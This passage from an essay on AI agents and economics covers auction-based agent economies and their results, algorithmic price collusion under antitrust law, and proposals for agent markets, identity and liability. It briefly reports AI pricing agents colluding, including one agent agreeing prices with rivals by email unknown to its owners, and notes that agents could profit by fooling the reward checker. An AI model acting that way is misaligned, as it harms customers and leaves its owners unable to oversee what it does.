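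Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, recommend applying the economics of employment to AI agents, arguing that agents, like employees, know things their supervisors don't and sometimes want different things. An employer who can't see how hard someone works can pay a bonus for good results, and a buyer who can't judge quality can ask for a warranty. But a bonus motivates an employee because effort is tiring and money makes up for it. It will influence an AI agent only if the agent's training or instructions lead it to pursue the bonus. Monitoring should carry over more easily, because it can reveal bad conduct whatever the agent wants.

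### Auctions that decide which agents work

Penalties have a more reliable effect when the designer also controls which agents survive. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard and MIT, describes such a system. All its agents run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves suited to the situation enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first to act. An agent keeps any reward its action earns.

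Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 5 and a checker bids 6, and a correct answer earns 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Calculator | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Checker | 6 | 10 | 4 |

If the calculator keeps making mistakes, the checker pays 6 and receives nothing. Once the checker goes bankrupt, nobody pays the calculator for its work, and it starts losing money too. Losses thus pass back along the chain to the agent that caused the failure, without anyone having to trace the mistake.

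Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that run out of money and replaces them, often with corrected versions, and it makes new variants of the richest. In the best run, a group of Llama 3.1 agents went from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of maths problems, ahead of a single agent on the same model with no limit on its role (51.9%). *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, also gives these figures. But the average across runs was 43.9%, which is worse than the single agent.

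| Task | Average | Best run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (correct answers) | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial research (correct answers) | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent |
| Scientific research (accuracy) | 8.5% | 20.0% | 1.8% average and 5.0% best, another self-improving system |
| Moving data between computers (cost, lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, another self-improving system |

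On financial research, removing the auctions lowered the average only from 52.5% to 48.0%. The average fell to 33.5% when the system stopped making variants of rich agents, and to 26.0% when it stopped replacing failed agents. Selection therefore seems to have mattered more than bidding. The agents also don't choose their bids. The system sets each agent's bid once, slightly above its competitors' bids, so that the agent gets a first chance to act.

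In this economy the system, not the individual agent, learns from a loss, by deleting the agent and writing a different one. Qi and colleagues built in the conditions for selection that Alchian's argument requires. The economy also has one owner and one measure of success. If wrong answers could fool the checker that awards the reward, the agents that produced them would get rich and multiply.

Agents are easy to copy, but an economy made up of copies may not work as a market. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that bid for a half-finished task, work on it and sell it on. Suppose two identical agents each value a task at £5, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Both bid £5 and the winner makes nothing, so neither has a reason to take part. If the other agent values the task at only £4, the winner pays £4 and keeps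 £1. If there is no other bidder, the winner can pay almost nothing, and the agent that did the previous step can't recover its computing costs. In the study's tests, markets of similar but not identical agents avoided both problems, let agents make a profit and solved more tasks than systems with a central controller.

### Collusion without an agreement

If two vending-machine owners agree by email to charge £3, they form an illegal cartel. If each sees the other's price and keeps charging £3 without agreeing to, customers pay the same extra £50 a day, but the owners have probably broken no law. The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, all of which require an agreement. The problem is older than AI. The economist Tibor Scitovsky argued in 1941 that firms that learn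 from experience will sooner or later behave as though they had combined.

Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents kept prices high without communicating, so they fall into this gap. When agents agree on prices by email, as Claude Fable 5 did with its rivals, there is an agreement, but the owners may know nothing about it. Criminal cases under the Sherman Act also require intent, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

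Courts have been cautious even when competitors share software. In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a lawsuit over Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing program. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* reports that the court wanted other evidence of an agreement between the hotels. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that a US Justice Department official has since said prosecutors may pursue competitors who agree "through architecture, through information sharing". Under that wording, firms might reach an agreement in more ways, but an agreement is still required.

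California has gone further than other states by banning, since January 2026, the use of a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that an algorithm is "common" if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data. If two shops rent the same language model and show it each other's prices, the model might meet that definition. But a violation still requires a conspiracy or pressure on someone to adopt a price. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* therefore points out that the law may not ban much that wasn't already illegal. The law does make lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint has to make a conspiracy plausible but doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently, according to an analysis by the California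 Legislature.

Lawyers disagree about whether older laws already cover independent pricing agents (Fisher, 2025). Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that they do, because tacit collusion between algorithms counts as a tacit agreement. A long-standing objection to punishing tacit collusion is that a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' prices. Sethi replies that a court could instead order the firm to stop using an algorithm that produces collusive prices.

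The pricing experiments give that proposal some support, since changing an agent's instructions or the data it sees can lower prices substantially. But the failure of the written ban suggests that a court should not accept a new sentence in the instructions as enough. It would need to see tests of how the agent sets prices, and the results might not hold against different rivals.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister who works on competition policy, proposed a way to gather such evidence in a June 2026 speech, *Competition policy for invisible agents* (Australian Treasury, 2026). He said that firms should keep records of a pricing agent's instructions, data, model changes and prices. He suggested that regulators could also send out test agents as mystery shoppers, varying details such as the buyer's apparent income or urgency. He wanted agents that claim to serve a customer to disclose any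 payments from sellers, and markets to stay open to businesses that lack a favoured technical connection.

Leigh also wanted firms to be responsible for the agents they deploy, citing a Canadian tribunal that in 2024 made Air Canada compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Holding firms responsible would help when an agent breaks an existing law, but it would not make quiet price-matching illegal, because firms would still be liable only for what the law forbids. Leigh also warned that complicated rules can protect large firms, which can afford to comply when small competitors can't.

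### Markets designed for agents

People could build new markets for AI agents instead of fitting them into existing ones. Tomašev and colleagues call such a set of markets a "sandbox economy" and argue for designing it before one grows by accident. Part of their reason is the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices that automated trading probably helped to cause. A similar crash among agents might do less damage to the wider economy if the agents traded in their own currency and people controlled its exchange for ordinary money.

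Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of this currency, which their agents could spend on things like computing time. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 100 credits, and Ann's agent pays 70 for the fastest computers tonight. Ben's agent accepts slower ones and saves all 100 for next week. The result counts as fair if neither would rather have the other's computing time and unspent credits than their own.

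Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets would not make the agents equally good at spending them. In Anthropic's Project Deal, everyone had $100, but people with the stronger model got better prices. People who don't use agents would have no say in the auctions. A user could also cheat by registering ten times and collecting 1,000 credits. To prevent this, the proposal would require proof that each account belongs to a different person, perhaps through people who vouch for one another or an iris scan.

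One proposal for making reputation work would give each agent a lasting identifier and signed certificates of its past transactions. Regulators could withdraw the certificates of agents that cheat, or even ban deals with unregistered agents. But the proposal also allows throwaway identifiers for agents created for temporary tasks. If a market accepted these on the same terms as lasting ones, a cheat could start again under a new name.

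Hadfield and Koh consider requiring a registered person or company to answer for each agent. But the law rarely holds people responsible for things they couldn't foresee or prevent, and agents with broad instructions are unpredictable. The law could instead make agents legal persons, as companies are, with assets that a court could seize. That would compensate victims, but only up to what the agent owns. If an agent with £1,000 causes £50,000 of damage, and the court can't reach its owner, the owner has little reason to be careful. A permanent record could also shut a useful agent out of the market for good after one accidental breach of contract.

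Market rules that work well for people may not suit AI agents. The double auction, for example, worked badly for the GPT-5.4 agents described earlier. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* concludes that markets for such agents may need different designs, and the right design could change with each new model.

Someone also has to enforce the rules. Leigh asked who would write them, who would pay to connect and who could appeal against exclusion. If agents can choose between marketplaces, a strict marketplace may lose sellers to one that doesn't check identities, much as states that limited interest rates lost banks to South Dakota. Rules for agents would be harder to escape if they applied based on where the customer is, as California's car-exhaust limits do.
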